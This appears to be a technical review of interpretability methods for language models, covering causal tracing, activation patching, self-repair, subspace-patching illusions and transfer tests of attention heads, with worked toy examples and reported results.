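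None of this contradicts the mediation estimate. Tracing measures how the original answer reaches the output, while an editor only needs some way to produce a different answer. In the drug example, where y = 3x + 4m, aspirin carried 8 of the total effect of 11. Someone who wanted a total of 20 could add the missing 9 through aspirin or by another route, and either way aspirin would still have carried 8 of the original 11. Hase and colleagues agree, and they credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token. But their results undermine the use of traces to choose a layer for editing, and the use of successful edits to confirm a trace.

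### Noise, swapped subjects and the choice of metric

Another problem is that the estimate depends on how the researcher damages the prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the tracing of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, comparing added noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. The peak was no longer prominent with swapped subjects, and across several settings it was two to five times lower than with noise.

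They suspect that noise puts the model in states that never occur in normal use. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small on the two-name task, with prompts like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Three attention heads copy the right name, here "Mary", to the output. On ordinary prompts, these heads gave that name 0.58 of their attention on average. When noise obscured the second "John", they divided their attention almost evenly between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that guide these three brought back the full preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

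Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. A component that only signals that a city's name comes next responds the same way to both landmarks, so adding noise can reveal it but swapping the landmarks cannot, and both measurements would be right. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that results obtained with noise are false, and for some arithmetic problems the swap gave the sharper peak.

Much of the apparent importance of the subject's last token also came from using probability as the metric. With swapped subjects, the total effect on the last token was 4.33 times the total on the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by the difference between two logits.

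Measuring effects by probability can also miss harmful components. In the task with two names, swapping a name lowered the right answer's probability to 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it by at most another 0.03. The test missed one of the two harmful heads that earlier work had identified. The difference between logits has no lower limit.

Another concern is that Meng and colleagues restored windows of ten layers in the original study, because restoring a single MLP layer generally had a negligible effect. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. A window's effect belongs to the whole group of layers, so its peak is weak evidence about the layer in the middle.

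### Layers that make up for a loss

Removing a component raises a different difficulty, because the rest of the network may react. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer during factual recall, another compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared how much a head's own output adds to the logit of the right next token, which they call its direct effect, with how much that logit falls when they replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text. Their direct effect is not the same as Pearl's, which bypasses the mediator.

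Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2. The rest of the network has then repaired 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this kind of repair in several model families, mostly in later layers. The repair was incomplete on average and varied a lot from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Some of the repair comes from the rescaling a transformer applies before it calculates logits. The rescaling divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. If a head's output points the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter, so the remaining components end up slightly larger after the division than they were with the head in place. If the right answer's logit is 15, a 2% increase adds 0.3. On the tokens where a head mattered most, this made up for very roughly 30% of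 the head's direct effect.

Repair also comes from later neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for 10% of a head's direct effect. The neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt.

The measured effect is still correct when repair occurs. The fall of 0.2 is the effect of removing the head, including the rest of the network's reaction, and the 0.5 is what the head contributes when everything else works normally. A small fall therefore does not prove that the head does little. Rushing and Nanda think that searches for the main components of a mechanism are fairly safe, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, but these searches may misclassify borderline components.

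Causal tracing is less exposed, since it restores activations instead of removing them.

### Patching a pathway the model was not using

A patch may even create the effect it seems to discover. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network small enough to work through by hand. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and then calculates

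y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so the output equals the input. The third value carries the signal. The output ignores the first value, and the second is always zero.

Next we patch only the direction (1, 1, 0), which mixes the first two values, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden values in the two runs are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Their difference along that direction is (2, 2, 0), so the patched values are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as in the run with x = 5. Yet neither of the two values the patch changed carries the signal. The first differs between the runs but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but never varies without the patch. The patch changes the output by transferring variation from the first value to the second.

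The same can happen in the MLPs of a transformer. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations have no effect. Makelov and colleagues trained a search procedure to find directions that carry the order of the two names in prompts like the one about John and Mary. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. Values above 100% mean the preference reversed on average.

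| What they patched in layer 8 | Preference removed |
| --- | --- |
| All MLP activations | −8% |
| One direction in the MLP activations | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction after a similar removal | 127.5% |

In the first two rows, replacing all of the MLP layer's activations slightly strengthened the right answer, but replacing one direction within them removed almost half of the preference for it. The layer as a whole was not passing on the order of the names, so replacing the single direction must have created a combination of activations that the prompts do not produce.

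This may also explain the editing results. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights, so ROME could change a fact by activating an unused pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop the search procedure, argue that the test for an illusion, which removes the ignored part of a direction, would classify even the third hidden value in the toy network as an illusion. They calculate that the rest of that direction moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

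This calculation depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Restoring it to full length was expected to worsen the result, but the output is then 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction affects the output in a network with a single output. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works. In GPT-2, the test did distinguish the two directions.

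Their other objections are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the effect still matters, because three such components together would reverse the answer. In the experiment on facts, the search used only one pair of facts. A direction trained to turn one answer into another may do only that, so there is no reason to expect it to explain how the model recalls other facts.

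### Choosing the mediator

Researchers in this dispute have chosen different mediators: a whole residual-stream vector, a block of ten MLPs, an attention head, or a direction. Their choice can determine whether they find anything.

Wu and colleagues trained directions to carry the order of the names and counted how often a patch changed the answer as predicted. Patching a direction in layer 8's combined attention output did so about 48% of the time, but patching a direction confined to any single head in that layer never did. Two heads that earlier work had singled out were the most important, but patching them together did so less than 20% of the time. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would have concluded that the layer did not carry the order of the names.

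Sparse autoencoder features do not settle the choice either. Hu and colleagues note that these features are only one way to divide up a model's activity.

Even the toy network has this problem. If we rotate its hidden layer, the misleading direction takes the role of the third value, and the network still computes the same function. Wu and colleagues compare this to writing x as x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways and cancels one of them. The arithmetic doesn't determine which copy is the real one. In a transformer we have better reason to prefer one direction over the other, because a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of physically separate parts, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

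### When any account can pass

The problem grows as researchers allow more complicated mappings between a network and the algorithm they think it uses. Suppose a network reports whether a + b is even. It might determine whether each number is even and compare the results, or it might add the numbers and check the last digit.

If every pair of numbers produces a different hidden state, we can write a table that labels each state with the intermediate values the first account requires. To test that account, we "change" whether a is even by moving the network to another state with the right label. We can always pick one that leads to the predicted answer, so the test succeeds. A different table would make the second account pass too. Both accounts pass because we built the tables knowing which states lead to which answers.

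This is why even untrained networks appeared to implement an algorithm in the result by Denis Sutter and others. Restricting the mapping to straight directions prevents most of this, but it requires assuming that the network stores its variables that way. It also helps to test the mapping on examples that weren't used to construct it. The experiment with a single pair of facts had no such test.

Some explanations may be more stable in general outline than in detail. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. But effects measured on single prompts are noisy. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes work by Maxime Méloux and others in which small changes to the inputs or settings changed which components appeared to form the mechanism.

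### A stress test of attention heads

Quirke's own experiments, from June 2026, applied four tests to attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The tasks were arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

1. Removing the head harms one kind of task more than the others.
2. A probe can read information about the task from the head's activation.
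3. After the head has been removed, restoring its activation on the same prompt repairs the harm.
4. Moving its activation to a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the first operation.

Many heads passed the first three tests. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock-time problems, and by no more than 0.486 on any other kind. Restoring the most important of the five while the model processed the prompt reversed 82% of the harm. But when Quirke moved that head's activation from an addition problem to a subtraction problem, the model did not start adding. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose more, by 1.338, when the activation came from another subtraction problem. The head evidently carried something about the context in general.

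Without that control, the increase of 1.209 would have looked like a success. Other heads had hardly any effect in the new prompt:

| Model and task | Harm repaired on the same prompt | Change in log-probability of the transferred answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, digits | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B, comparisons | 95% | −0.21 |
| Mistral 7B, dates | 102% | +0.001 |

In the paper's main comparison, all eight heads or groups of heads that repaired the harm during the prompt failed the fourth test. This is fairly strong evidence that passing the first three tests does not imply passing the fourth. It is weaker evidence that no component carries a movable instruction, because Quirke ran the complete transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and only on attention heads.

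The sensitivity controls also gave mixed results. Adding a known task direction to an incomplete Qwen prompt raised success on comparisons from 27% to 80%, so the method can detect a movable state. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In small networks trained for the purpose, the transfer overrode the instruction in one of three cases and was inconclusive in the other two. Transfer between prompts can also work in large models, as it did for the heads in Llama 3 70B that carried a word pattern's rule from one prompt to another.

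### From an effect to a role

An indirect effect is specific to one pair of inputs, one mediator and one metric. A claim about a component's role also implies something about inputs and interventions that nobody has tried yet. Meng and colleagues measured an effect of 8.7 percentage points at the last token of the subject. That measurement is still valid, but their use of noise and probability probably made the site look more distinct than it otherwise would have.

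"This layer stores the fact" is a claim about the layer's role, and most of the predictions that follow from it have not come true. An edit should work best where the trace is strongest, but for individual facts it does not. An edit that replaced a stored fact should also change related statements. But Meng and colleagues found that associations work in only one direction, so linking the Space Needle to a new city does not change the model's answer when asked for Seattle's famous landmark. Makelov and colleagues cite further studies in which an edit often failed to change facts that follow from the edited one.

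The narrower claim is better supported. Middle MLP layers seem to contribute to recalling facts about a subject, since freezing them blocked the recovery that restoring an earlier state would otherwise have produced. But nobody has shown that any one of these layers stores a fact, or what the layers compute when they help recall it.
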